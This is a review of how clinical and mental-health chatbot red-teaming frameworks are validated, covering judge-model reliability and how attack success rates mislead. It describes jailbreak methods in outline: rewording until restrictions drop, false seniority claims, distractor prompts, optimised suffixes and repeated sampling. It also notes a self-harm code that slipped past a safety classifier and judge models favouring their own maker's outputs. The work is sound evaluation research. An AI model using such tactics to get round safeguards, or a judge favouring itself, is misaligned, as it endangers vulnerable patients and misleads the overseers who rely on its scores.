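# Validating red-teaming frameworks: the evidence that a safety evaluation measures real vulnerabilities

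## What a red-teaming framework is and what validating one means

Red teaming is the practice of probing a system with difficult or hostile inputs to find unsafe behaviour. With large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it mostly means writing to the model as a confused, desperate or manipulative user might, and judging the responses. In a fairly simple example, described in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals put 376 prompts to versions of ChatGPT, and six medically trained reviewers then reviewed the answers. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate.

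Red teamers traditionally wanted a description of what could go wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that they increasingly want a number, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge decides made the system behave unsafely. Once a hospital or a developer uses that number to decide whether patients may use a chatbot, the procedure that produced it, called the red-teaming framework, needs checking as well. Validating the framework means gathering evidence that its findings correspond to vulnerabilities, meaning repeatable unsafe behaviours that could cause harm under conditions that occur in use.

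### The five components

VERA-MH, a framework from the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version. Like other clinical frameworks, VERA-MH has five parts, any of which can fail while the others work: scenarios, a way of running them, a rubric, scorers and a summary score.

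A scenario is one test case, either a single prompt or a whole conversation. VERA-MH builds its scenarios from 100 invented users, called personas. Clinicians assigned a high suicide risk to 30% of the personas, medium to 30%, low to 30% and none to 10%, and varied their age, isolation, recent triggers and willingness to disclose. Scenario sets usually fail by leaving cases out. An earlier version of VERA-MH had ten personas, none of them under 18, so it could not find failures in conversations with minors. Real users also write things that a panel of clinicians would be unlikely to invent. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the lead authors' employer. One user had worked out a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency, and Ash's safety classifier did not react to later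 messages in that code.

People, scripts or simulated users can then run the scenarios. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) used scripts. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 written scenarios, and the team drew 690 at random, added adversarial rewordings and tested eleven models. Scripts are easy to repeat, but they cannot adapt to the chatbot's replies. Belli and colleagues rejected scripts for that reason, and also rejected having people pretend to be patients, which is expensive, slow and ethically awkward. VERA-MH instead uses a simulated user, a language model that plays the patient.

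Simulated users can behave unrealistically. The early ones in VERA-MH wrote grammatical, multi-paragraph messages, put their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Hardly anyone types like that, even if the persona is clinically sound. Simulated users may also depart from their personas. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 90 simulated conversations and rate how openly each user disclosed risk. The ratings matched the level that the persona prescribed only 36.5% of the time. A user meant to be guarded may therefore talk freely, which makes the test easier than intended. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from Belli and colleagues. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they recommend scripting patients' answers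 in advance, so that a chatbot can ask questions without the test depending on a simulated patient. Scripted answers probably suit a short triage exchange better than a long conversation about despair.

The rubric is the scoring guide, and VERA-MH's covers five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects potential risk, confirms it, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and keeps to the boundaries of an AI. The top rating on each dimension is "Best Practice" and the bottom one is "High Potential for Harm". A middle rating, "Suboptimal", covers flawed replies that are unlikely to hurt anyone, and scorers choose "Not Relevant" when a dimension doesn't apply to the conversation. Scorers follow a flow of up to 35 questions, most severe first, and the first bad answer within a dimension determines its rating. Every poor rating can therefore be traced to a specific behaviour, but, as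 Bentley and colleagues acknowledge, a different answer to a single question can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

Rubrics can also miss safeguards. VERA-MH scores only the chatbot's text, so it gives no credit for a pop-up warning or a handover to a human outside the conversation, and it underrates products that rely on either. Researchers also still publish rubrics before validating them. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) came out before any test of its inter-rater reliability (agreement between independent raters), construct validity or clinical usefulness.

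The scorers who apply the rubric may be clinicians or a judge model, which is a language model that scores responses in the clinicians' place. Scoring can be poor even when the rubric is well written. *PatientHub* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for simulating patients, warns that judge models' scores can change with a rubric's phrasing and may track surface features such as response length. It also cites earlier work in which judge models' scores for the fidelity of simulated patients agreed only weakly with experts' ratings, or even ran opposite to them. Judge models are therefore a poor substitute for experts in rating how believable a simulated patient is.

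The last component is the summary score. VERA-MH reports a grid of dimensions against ratings, with percentages calculated over the relevant conversations only. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) thought it unwise to reduce safety to one number, though they conceded that a grid makes chatbots harder to compare. A single rate is easier to compare but also easier to misread, because it depends heavily on how the framework combines its attempts. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of answering a question dangerously on each independent try. With one try per question, the expected attack success rate is 1%. With the same chatbot and judge but a hundred tries per question, and a success recorded if any of them works, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

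An adaptive attack searches for failures, so its success rate doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking program that can alter a medical exam question in six ways over as many as five rounds, stopping when the model errs or the search budget runs out. The program started only from questions that a model had first answered correctly, and it caused errors on 94% of them. This result shows how little pressure the models withstand, but it doesn't estimate how many patients would receive a wrong answer, because patients don't keep rewording a question until the reply is wrong.

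### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A red-teaming framework tests whether a model is safe. Validating the framework means checking whether it would give the same result again and whether that result reflects a real vulnerability. The two are easy to confuse because their terms overlap. The V in VERA-MH stands for "validation", meaning validation of the chatbot, while Bentley and colleagues validate VERA-MH itself in a separate study. *The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for clinical red teaming whose validation was still under way at publication. The framework includes true and false positive rates, but these measure how well the tested model recognises harmful content, not how well PIEE finds faults in the model.

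Whether a framework is valid and whether the model it tests is safe are separate questions. A sound framework may show that a model is dangerous, which is the main reason for having one. A model may also pass a framework that almost any model would pass.

Reliability is how far repeated or independent scoring of the same material gives the same result. Validity is how far evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. Suppose a chatbot gives twenty replies to patients with crushing chest pain. Ten wrongly tell the patient to rest and wait, and ten correctly send the patient to emergency care. A poorly designed rubric has one item, "Does the reply address the patient by name?", and counts a "no" as unsafe. Two nurses score all twenty replies and agree on every one, so the scoring is perfectly reliable. But the scores carry no information about harm, because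 five of the ten dangerous replies and five of the ten correct ones use the patient's name. Chouldechova and colleagues give an even clearer example, a definition under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that a framework or judge model detects, and specificity is the share of acceptable behaviour that it correctly passes. In the nurses' scores, both were 5 of 10, which is what flipping a coin would achieve on average. Calculating either figure requires a reference standard. This is the best available verdict on which replies were really dangerous, and it is often a consensus of clinicians.

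A framework's sensitivity depends on how many of a chatbot's faults its scenarios provoke and how many of those its judge model detects. Bentley and colleagues, all employees of Spring Health, compared four judge models with the clinicians' consensus. When clinicians had rated the chatbot's behaviour "High Potential for Harm", the judge models gave the same rating 77% to 85% of the time. Those figures cover only faults that had already appeared in a conversation. If a framework's scenarios provoked 60% of a chatbot's faults and its judge detected 80% of those, the framework would find 48% of the faults.

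The share of a judge model's flags that are correct also depends on how common the problem is. Stamatis and colleagues tested a judge that flags talk of suicide or self-harm on 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, which clinicians reviewed without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged all six conversations that clinicians confirmed, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 54%. It correctly passed 589 of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. Yet only 6 of its 11 flags were correct, because real cases were so rare. In a test set where half the conversations involved such risk, the same error rates would make nearly every flag correct. Red-teaming sets usually contain many problem conversations by design, so the share of correct flags in testing may overstate the share to expect on ordinary traffic.

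Five kinds of evidence help show whether a framework can be trusted. The first is agreement among clinicians, and between clinicians and the judge model, which shows whether the scoring is repeatable. Researchers usually report it as a coefficient that corrects for chance. The second is a comparison of the scenarios with real clinical conversations, which shows whether the test conditions occur in use. Third, investigators can deliberately build a defect into a system and check whether the framework detects it. Fourth, they can test prediction by comparing scores from before release with the system's later behaviour with real users. This comparison matters because, as Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write in *Reality Check*, red teaming identifies failures while field testing determines their extent in regular use. The fifth kind is incidents, which are harmful or nearly harmful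 events in real use that people have linked to an AI system. They show whether the framework tests for the problems that actually hurt patients.

### Two costly errors

A framework that misses real faults gives false reassurance, and the first version of VERA-MH came close to doing this. For Belli and colleagues' 2025 concept paper, 15 licensed clinicians rated 75 simulated conversations, with at least three rating each one. They found the simulated users highly realistic (4.1 out of 5 on average), but the judge model rated the conversations much more favorably than they did. It gave "Best Practice" in 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% of the clinicians'. Clinicians chose "Actively Damaging", then the harshest rating, 7% of the time, and the judge never chose it. A developer who ran that version without clinicians would have seen no sign of the conversations they considered most harmful.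 The exact number of missed faults is uncertain because the clinicians were an unreliable reference standard, with any two of them giving the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. Still, there is little doubt that the judge was too lenient. Spring Health found the problem by checking the judge against people, and has since reworked both the judge and the rubric.

The opposite error is to report faults that are not real, which blocks useful tools and leads developers to fix the wrong thing. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on written cases. Their headline result was that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the answer key required. Fraile Navarro and colleagues traced this figure to four cases, each in 16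 variants, and gave the basic version of each case to six other leading models.

The under-triage rate depended on the answer format. The models under-triaged 17% of the time when they had to pick a letter from A to D under the original exam-style instructions. When the cases were in a patient's own words, the rate was 21% if the models had to pick a letter and 50% if they could answer freely. Many of the free answers were hard to call failures. To a patient with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. Two judge models, told to score the main recommendation and disregard the contingencies, often recorded this as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". In a companion experiment, the letter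 format made the model look worse. On one asthma case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked the emergency letter in 4 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose.

None of this shows that the models are safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and the models wrote a new answer for each format, so the advice may have changed along with the score. In most runs under every format, one asthma case described by symptoms alone was rated below an emergency. That could be a real vulnerability or a mistake in the answer key, because the study's own physician reviewer disagreed with the key on the asthma cases. The re-test does show that the 51.6% figure is a poor guide to fixing the model. A developer who relied on it would push the model to escalate more often, yet across all 60 cases in the re-test, the judges marked free-text answers as too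 urgent more often than not urgent enough, by 170 judgements to 137.

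## What published clinical frameworks have shown so far

Trabilsy and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published the PIEE framework in June 2025, along with an outline of a planned study to validate it. The outline shows which kinds of evidence they thought they needed and which they left out.

### PIEE and its announced study

The framework is named after its four phases. In Planning and Preparation, a team decides what to test and lists the system's known defences and weaknesses. A children's emergency department, for instance, might test how a model triages infants with fever. In Information Gathering and Prompt Generation, the team studies the model and writes hostile prompts. It may reword a request until the model drops its restrictions (jailbreaking), claim a senior role to see whether the model defers (social engineering), or hide a dangerous question among harmless ones (a distractor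 attack). The team then gives the model the prompts in the Execution phase, and in Evaluation it scores the responses and retests as the model and the threats change.

The evaluation phase uses many metrics. Testers time the responses, label their truthfulness with categories from TruthfulQA (a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods), and check for stereotyping with questions adapted from the bias benchmark BBQ. They also count "vulnerabilities detected and remediated", meaning the harmful elements in a scenario that the tested model identifies and responds to. This count, like PIEE's true and false positive rates, measures the model's performance rather than the framework's.

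Raters also answer seven questions about each response on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most dangerous. "Yes" is the good answer to five of the questions, such as whether the model avoids harmful outputs, but the bad answer to the two about favouring or mistreating groups of patients. A rater who takes 5 to mean "strongly agree" would mark a safe response as highly dangerous on five items, so two careful raters could follow these instructions and still disagree. The paper's own worked example, about a diabetic patient awaiting a nose operation, may contain a similar mistake. A reply that failed to put safety first received "low ratings", which mean safe on this scale.

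Trabilsy and colleagues call PIEE conceptual and write that it has "no finalized validation data". In their study, which covers three clinical domains, teams of clinicians, informatics experts and ethicists apply PIEE to existing tools, including diagnostic assistants and documentation software. The study is prospective and observational, so the researchers decide in advance what to record but don't assign any teams to another method for comparison. Each department takes part for three months. Blinded reviewers independently check the results, but Trabilsy and colleagues don't specify what information is hidden from them. Hiding only the model's name would remove bias about brands but wouldn't test whether reviewers independently reach the team's verdict, which would require hiding that verdict.

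The first of the study's four outcome measures is the number and severity of vulnerabilities found per scenario. This measure can't distinguish a sensitive framework from one that raises too many false alarms. If PIEE reports 30 problems in a documentation tool, a reader needs to know how many are real and how many others it missed. Blinded review could settle how many are real, but estimating the misses requires a list of faults from another source, which the announced design doesn't include.

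Inter-rater agreement on the ethical and clinical scores is evidence of reliability. It is the only outcome that clearly fits one of the five kinds of evidence set out earlier, and it should quickly reveal any confusion over the rating scale.

The team will also record how models change after repeated red teaming. Falling failure counts would suggest that PIEE's findings are specific enough to act on. However, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some failures disappear on retesting even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model fails each of 40 prompts half the time. A team that runs each prompt once will see about 20 failures. If it retests those 20, about 10 will pass, and the model will appear to have halved its failures. Running each prompt several times before and after a fix would remove most of this effect, especially if the team included prompts that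 the fix should not affect.

The last measure is feedback on usability, which may predict whether departments will adopt PIEE but doesn't show whether its findings are true. None of the four measures compares PIEE's findings with patient outcomes or incidents, even though the study covers existing clinical tools, for which a hospital could in principle collect both. Trabilsy and colleagues expected preliminary findings in the last quarter of 2025, but searches have found no published results.

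### What human testers found, and what they may have missed

Some of the earliest published results from other teams came from people typing prompts by hand. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* reports an exercise with 80 participants, though its results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old. Reviewers judged 25.8% of GPT-3.5's responses inappropriate, compared with 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o. About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors.

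Each of the 376 prompts went once to each of the four versions, so it is hard to tell a repeatable fault from a one-off bad answer. Chance could explain the organisers' observation that on 81 prompts GPT-3.5 responded appropriately and a newer version did not. If each version's failures had fallen on prompts at random, at the published rates, about 87 prompts would have shown the same pattern, so the 81 are weak evidence that the updates introduced faults. The 12 prompts that failed in all four versions are much better evidence of vulnerabilities. Random failures would have produced fewer than one such prompt, so most of the 12 probably reflect weaknesses that the versions share, although reviewers might have objected to almost any answer to a few of them.

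At a workshop attached to the 2024 Machine Learning for Healthcare conference, clinicians and computer scientists also looked for realistic prompts that led models to give harmful answers. The organisers then tried the prompts on all the models they had provided. Repeating prompts this way can show which failures recur across models, but not how often anyone in a clinic would write those prompts.

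*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* describes human testing on a far larger scale. According to its abstract, 6,234 licensed US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, helped evaluate more than 307,000 calls with an AI agent that provides patient education, follow-up and administrative support but does not diagnose. The share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 96.79% in Polaris 1.0, 98.75% in Polaris 2.0 and 99.38% in Polaris 3.0. The rate of severe-harm concerns rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to zero.

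These figures describe Polaris and are weak evidence of how well RWE-LLM finds faults. Clinicians could flag an error in any call, and internal nurses then reviewed the flagged calls and passed some to physicians. An error that nobody flagged would presumably count as correct advice. If the clinicians caught 70% of the errors, for example, the true rate of incorrect advice in the last version would be about 0.9%, not 0.62%. A second group of clinicians could estimate how many errors were missed by reviewing a random sample of unflagged calls. This would also show whether Polaris improved as much as the figures suggest, because fixing only the errors that reviewers notice lowers the measured rate faster than the true one.

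### How well the automated frameworks stand up to checking

Few organisations can assemble thousands of clinicians every time a model changes, so newer frameworks automate the attacks, the scoring or both. But a program may write an unfair question, or a judge model may mark an answer wrongly, and either error can repeat thousands of times before anyone notices.

The DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic) framework produced the altered exam questions that caused errors on 94% of previously correct answers. It also tests for privacy leaks, bias and hallucination (false or invented statements). *Beyond Benchmarks*, the 2025 preprint by Pan, Jian and colleagues, describes how they tested 15 models and includes the checks against clinicians. *Nature Health* published the work in July 2026, with the same headline rates as the preprint.

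Altering a question with a program may make its official answer wrong, so Pan and colleagues had two board-certified physicians check 100 examples of each of the three riskiest alterations. The physicians accepted 97% of the questions with an impossible vital sign or laboratory value inserted, and 96% of those that had been inverted (for example, to ask which treatment is *not* best). They accepted only 86% of the questions with extra answer choices, because some of the new choices were ambiguous rather than clearly wrong.

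Those figures are decent for a single alteration, but the attack gets up to five attempts, and one faulty question is enough to record a failure. If 5% of altered questions were faulty, a model that reached the fifth round would have received at least one of them 23% of the time. Physicians would learn more about the 94% figure by checking a sample of the successful attacks, where faulty questions are likely to be overrepresented.

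Open-ended answers, unlike multiple-choice ones, need a judge model to grade them. DAS takes some of its open-ended cases from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. On 197 responses to these cases, two physicians disagreed 10 times, and the judge model matched the final human verdict on 189, or 95.9%. On 200 responses from the privacy test, the physicians disagreed 4 times and the judge matched them on 186, or 93%. Pan and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1, of 0.952 for privacy. They cite this figure in their discussion as evidence for the judge, but their description of the methods shows that it measures agreement between the two physicians.

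The judge's 93% score may be less impressive than it looks. The models leaked private information in about 86% of the scenarios even before the attacks began. If violations were equally common among the 200 responses, a judge that flagged every response would have scored about 86%. Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity would show how much better the judge is than that.

The hallucination detector has weaker support. Pan and colleagues tested it on 260 responses, 131 faulty and 129 sound, and it classified 81.9% correctly. The faulty responses came from the 80-participant exercise, where two medical students had reviewed each one and a third had settled disagreements. The sound ones came from HealthBench, and physicians had written or vetted them. The two groups therefore probably differ in style as well as accuracy, so a detector could separate many of them without checking any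 medical facts. The detector's instructions also included ten of the faulty responses as examples. When the team built the detector on Anthropic's Claude instead of OpenAI's models, its kappa with the human labels fell from 0.638 to 0.369.

The detector's errors affect the published hallucination rate as well. Pan and colleagues put the average at 74%, but their separate averages for proprietary and open-source models, 62.6% and 72.5%, work out at 66.6% across all 15. The gap is probably due to the Rogan–Gladen correction, which they applied to allow for detection errors:

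true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting for the detector's sensitivity of 83.2% and specificity of roughly 81% raises the observed rate of 66.6% to about 74%. The correction works only if the detector's error rates on new responses match those on the original 260, which is doubtful given how those 260 were assembled. The 74% also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because every prompt in the test had already made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 hallucinate.

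The company John Snow Labs provides less evidence for its framework in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*. GPT-5 scored the eleven models' responses to the 690 scenarios on a seven-dimension rubric, and people then reviewed 760 of the scores, about 10%. They focused on high-risk cases and disagreements but also checked some randomly chosen routine cases. The reviewers found that GPT-5 tended to overrate replies that sounded caring but left out a safety step, for instance when a user had chest pain or suicidal thoughts. This is a useful warning about judge models, but the developers give no agreement statistic and don't report how many scores the reviewers changed. They also write that people confirmed every final score, which seems inconsistent with a 10% review.

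The choice of GPT-5 as judge is another difficulty, because it was also one of the eleven models tested. It came second with a mean score of 0.979 out of 1, just behind a system called X-BAI, whose maker the paper doesn't identify. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last at 0.791, well below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.887. Gemini's low score might reflect a real weakness in the model or a fault in how the framework ran or scored it, and the published results don't show which.

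The developers argue that a model's worst score matters more than its average, since a single missed emergency can outweigh many good answers. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario. The clinical reasoning is persuasive, but the worst score can come from one response out of 690, so a single scoring mistake could produce it. Anyone relying on worst scores would need to read the responses behind them.

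### The most thorough check so far

SIM-VAIL, a framework for mental health conversations, has the strongest published validation of the group. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six intents, such as wanting help with a risky plan, to create 30 simulated users. A language model played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The model playing the user had instructions to provoke a failure and then stop. A judge model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of mental health risk. Scores for concerning behaviour were highest with simulated users with psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on.

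SIM-VAIL gave similar results when the team ran the same simulated user against the same chatbot again. The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency for which 1 is perfect, was 0.75. Scores from two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, correlated at 0.91. The judge also almost perfectly separated conversations the team had chosen as clearly high-risk from those it had chosen as clearly low-risk. However, clear-cut cases are the easiest to judge, and this test covered only the judge, so it doesn't show whether the simulated users would uncover a fault hidden in a chatbot.

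*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. During review, its editors asked for several experts instead of a single assessor, and one reviewer found the conclusions unpersuasive without human validation (*Peer Review File*, 2026). The team then recruited 27 clinicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The clinicians rated individual exchanges without knowing which chatbot was involved or what score the judge had given.

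The clinicians' 488 ratings correlated with the judge's scores at 0.49, while two clinicians rating the same exchange correlated with each other at only 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge is at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. That is fair, but it is a weak standard when clinicians agree so little. The judge probably agrees with shared clinical opinion more than 0.49 suggests, because much of the disagreement is noise in the individual ratings. Dividing 0.49 by the square root of 0.41, a standard correction for that noise, gives about 0.77. This assumes that the clinicians' errors are independent. If many of them overlook the same subtle harm, neither correlation will reveal it.

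Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, also scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely, at 0.73. This may be because whole conversations are easier to assess than single exchanges, or because Weilnhammer helped design the framework and shares its assumptions about what counts as harm. The outside clinicians' ratings are therefore stronger evidence.

The same clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' messages at 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% "clearly artificial". So the messages are plausible, but not necessarily typical of what vulnerable people write. One of the journal's reviewers noted that the team had accessed the chatbots through programming interfaces. The consumer apps may behave differently, since some remember earlier conversations.

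Weilnhammer and colleagues also checked for favouritism. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, when Anthropic models played the user and the judge. Its score rose to 1.9 when the team audited it again with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. They argue that this rules out favouritism because 1.9 is still below the 3.02 scored by the runner-up, GPT-5. But the 3.02 comes from the audit with Anthropic's models, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Auditing all nine chatbots both ways would be a fairer test. The suspicion of favouritism is reasonable because a reviewer had noticed that Claude rated its own responses as less concerning than GPT-5.2 rated them.

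### Who did the checking, and what is missing

The frameworks' developers ran or organised nearly all of this validation, as Spring Health did for VERA-MH. Outside physicians and clinicians supplied some of the ratings for DAS and SIM-VAIL, but the developers chose the samples, wrote the instructions and analysed the results. Everyone who wrote the John Snow Labs paper works for the company. One of SIM-VAIL's two corresponding authors works at Microsoft AI, whose Copilot was not among the nine chatbots tested. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it does mean that an independent team that repeated the DAS or SIM-VAIL checks on new samples would add more than another round by the original developers.

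Most of the evidence concerns scoring, probably because it is the easiest kind to collect. Clinicians can rate saved transcripts at any time, whereas testing prediction requires a system in use and access to its records. In the table, "partial" means that the evidence is relevant to the question but does not test it directly.

| Framework or exercise | Agreement between scorers | Scenarios compared with real use | Known or planted faults | Prediction of later behaviour | Comparison with incidents |
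|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIEE | Not found (planned) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 80-participant exercise | Partial: two reviewers and a tie-breaker | Partial: prompts drew on real-world cases | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Not in abstract |
| RWE-LLM | Partial: tiered review of flagged calls | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Not in abstract | Not in abstract |
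| DAS | Reported | Partial: physicians checked altered cases for validity | Partial: hallucination detector only | Not found | Not found |
| John Snow Labs | Partial: human review of about 10% of scores | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| SIM-VAIL | Reported | Partial: clinicians rated plausibility | Partial: judge model only | Not found | Not found |

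## Stating the claim a framework's results must support

Anyone validating a framework has to decide first which claim its results must support, because the claim determines what evidence is needed. A clinic that wants examples of bad chatbot answers for staff training needs far less evidence than a hospital that wants to tell patients a chatbot is safe. No published clinical framework has every kind of evidence, but not every use requires all of it.

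### Four claims and what each requires

The easiest claim to support is that a particular failure can occur. One transcript is enough if competent clinicians agree that the response is dangerous and a real user could plausibly have written the prompt. A few repeat runs show whether the failure recurs. The prompts needn't be typical, and the testers can search as hard as they like. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticisms because its purpose is to find examples rather than to measure anything.

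To support a claim that one system is safer than another, testers must also give both systems the same cases and the same number of attempts, apply the same definition of failure, and use enough cases that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The mix of cases can change which system looks safer. Suppose chatbot A gives a dangerous answer to 2% of questions about medicines and 20% of questions about suicide, while chatbot B does so for 10% of each. If half the test questions concern suicide, A fails 11% of the time and looks slightly worse than B. If only a tenth do, A fails 3.8% of the time and looks much better.

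To claim that failures occur at a given rate in use, testers need cases that match real traffic in content and proportion. They should also count one answer per question, as a user would receive it, and allow for the judge's errors. If a test set has too many hard cases, testers can sometimes correct for that by measuring the failure rate for each type of case and weighting it by how common that type is in real traffic. The 3.8% for chatbot A is an estimate of this kind, and it depends on the assumption that one question in ten concerns suicide.

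The hardest claim to support is that serious failures are absent or rare, because it rests on what testers did not find. A clean result is informative only if the framework would probably have found a serious failure had there been one. That requires broad scenarios, known sensitivity and many tests. A chatbot that fails seriously once in a thousand conversations still has a 74% chance of getting through 300 without a serious failure. The fall to zero severe-harm concerns in the Polaris 3.0 calls would need this support before anyone could read it as an absence of severe harm.

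Comparisons are probably the claims people most often make without adequate support. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft found faulty comparisons in several well-cited studies of jailbreaking, though they don't measure how common the problem is. Clinical frameworks are open to the same objection. John Snow Labs, for instance, ranked eleven models without publishing its judge's error rates for any of them.

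### From a broad concept to a score

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about these percentages as estimates of what would happen to other patients, and they would reject a comparison of two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. An attack success rate is also an estimate, but red teamers often don't make clear what it estimates, so readers can't tell whether two rates measure the same thing.

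The remedy comes from measurement theory, which social scientists use to quantify contested ideas such as democracy. Testers first precisely define a broad concept, such as safety (systematization). They then build an instrument, typically a set of prompts and a judge (operationalization), and run it to obtain a score (execution). According to Chouldechova and colleagues, many studies skip the definition and go straight from "safety" to the prompts and the judge. This omission is serious because more prompts or a better judge can reduce measurement error but can't repair a definition that leaves out the harm.

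For red teaming, they propose writing the definition as a probabilistic threat model with three parts. The success criteria, *s*, specify which responses an ideal expert would count as failures, a ruling the actual judge only approximates. The distribution of goals, *D*, describes what people ask for and how often. In clinical work the "attacker" may simply be a frightened patient, so *D* would describe patients' questions. The conditions, *C*, cover the testers' resources and constraints, such as whether they may develop an attack on the system they test.

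If each request gets one attempt, the quantity to estimate is the attack success probability:

α = Pr[s(R; P) = 1]

Here P is a request drawn at random from *D*, and R is the system's response under conditions *C*. If testers allow fifty attempts and count any success, they estimate a different quantity.

On this account, two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence: if testers knew both underlying probabilities exactly, comparing them would be relevant to the claim. The second is measurement validity: the scores measure those probabilities accurately, which requires that the prompts represent *D* and the judge's verdicts match *s* closely enough.

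### How a comparison goes wrong

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reported in *Catastrophic jailbreak of open-source LLMs via exploiting generation* that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. An established attack called GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a request, succeeded on 31%. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while GCG drew only one. The new attack may well be stronger, but comparing these two success rates can't establish that.

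Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the results depended on the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. They put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and sampled 49 responses to each request under each setting. With one response per request, about 20% of attempts succeeded under nearly every setting. When an attempt counted as a success if any of the 49 responses succeeded, the success rate rose markedly as randomness increased.

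The two results are compatible because a request with a small chance of working on any one attempt is likely to work at least once over many attempts. Suppose there are two requests. Under a cautious setting, one works 40% of the time and the other never does. Under a more random setting, they work 30% and 10% of the time. The average is 20% in both cases. But over 49 attempts at each request, the cautious setting almost always produces at least one success on the first request and never on the second, for a rate of about 50%, while the random setting almost always produces at least one success on both.

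In another experiment, the team took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Comprehensive assessment of jailbreak attacks against LLMs*, and sent each one without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B fifty times at high randomness. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the comparison had scored 88% with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and Llama 2 is an old model. Even so, a clinical team that reports the best of many attacks should also report the result of sending the unaltered request the same number of times.

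Measurement validity can fail even when both systems get the same number of attempts. Some of the requests Chu and colleagues treated as harmful were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven borderline and two acceptable. A high success rate on those ten requests is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

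The judge can also make two equally safe systems appear different if its sensitivity or specificity differs between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the first system, but 76% and 84% on the second. In 100 replies from the first system, it would flag 45 of the 50 real failures and 15 of the 50 acceptable replies, for a total of 60. If the sensitivity and specificity were the same for both systems, a judge that did better than chance would shrink a real difference but keep the order. Such a judge can therefore be good enough to compare two systems even if it is too inaccurate to estimate either one's failure rate.

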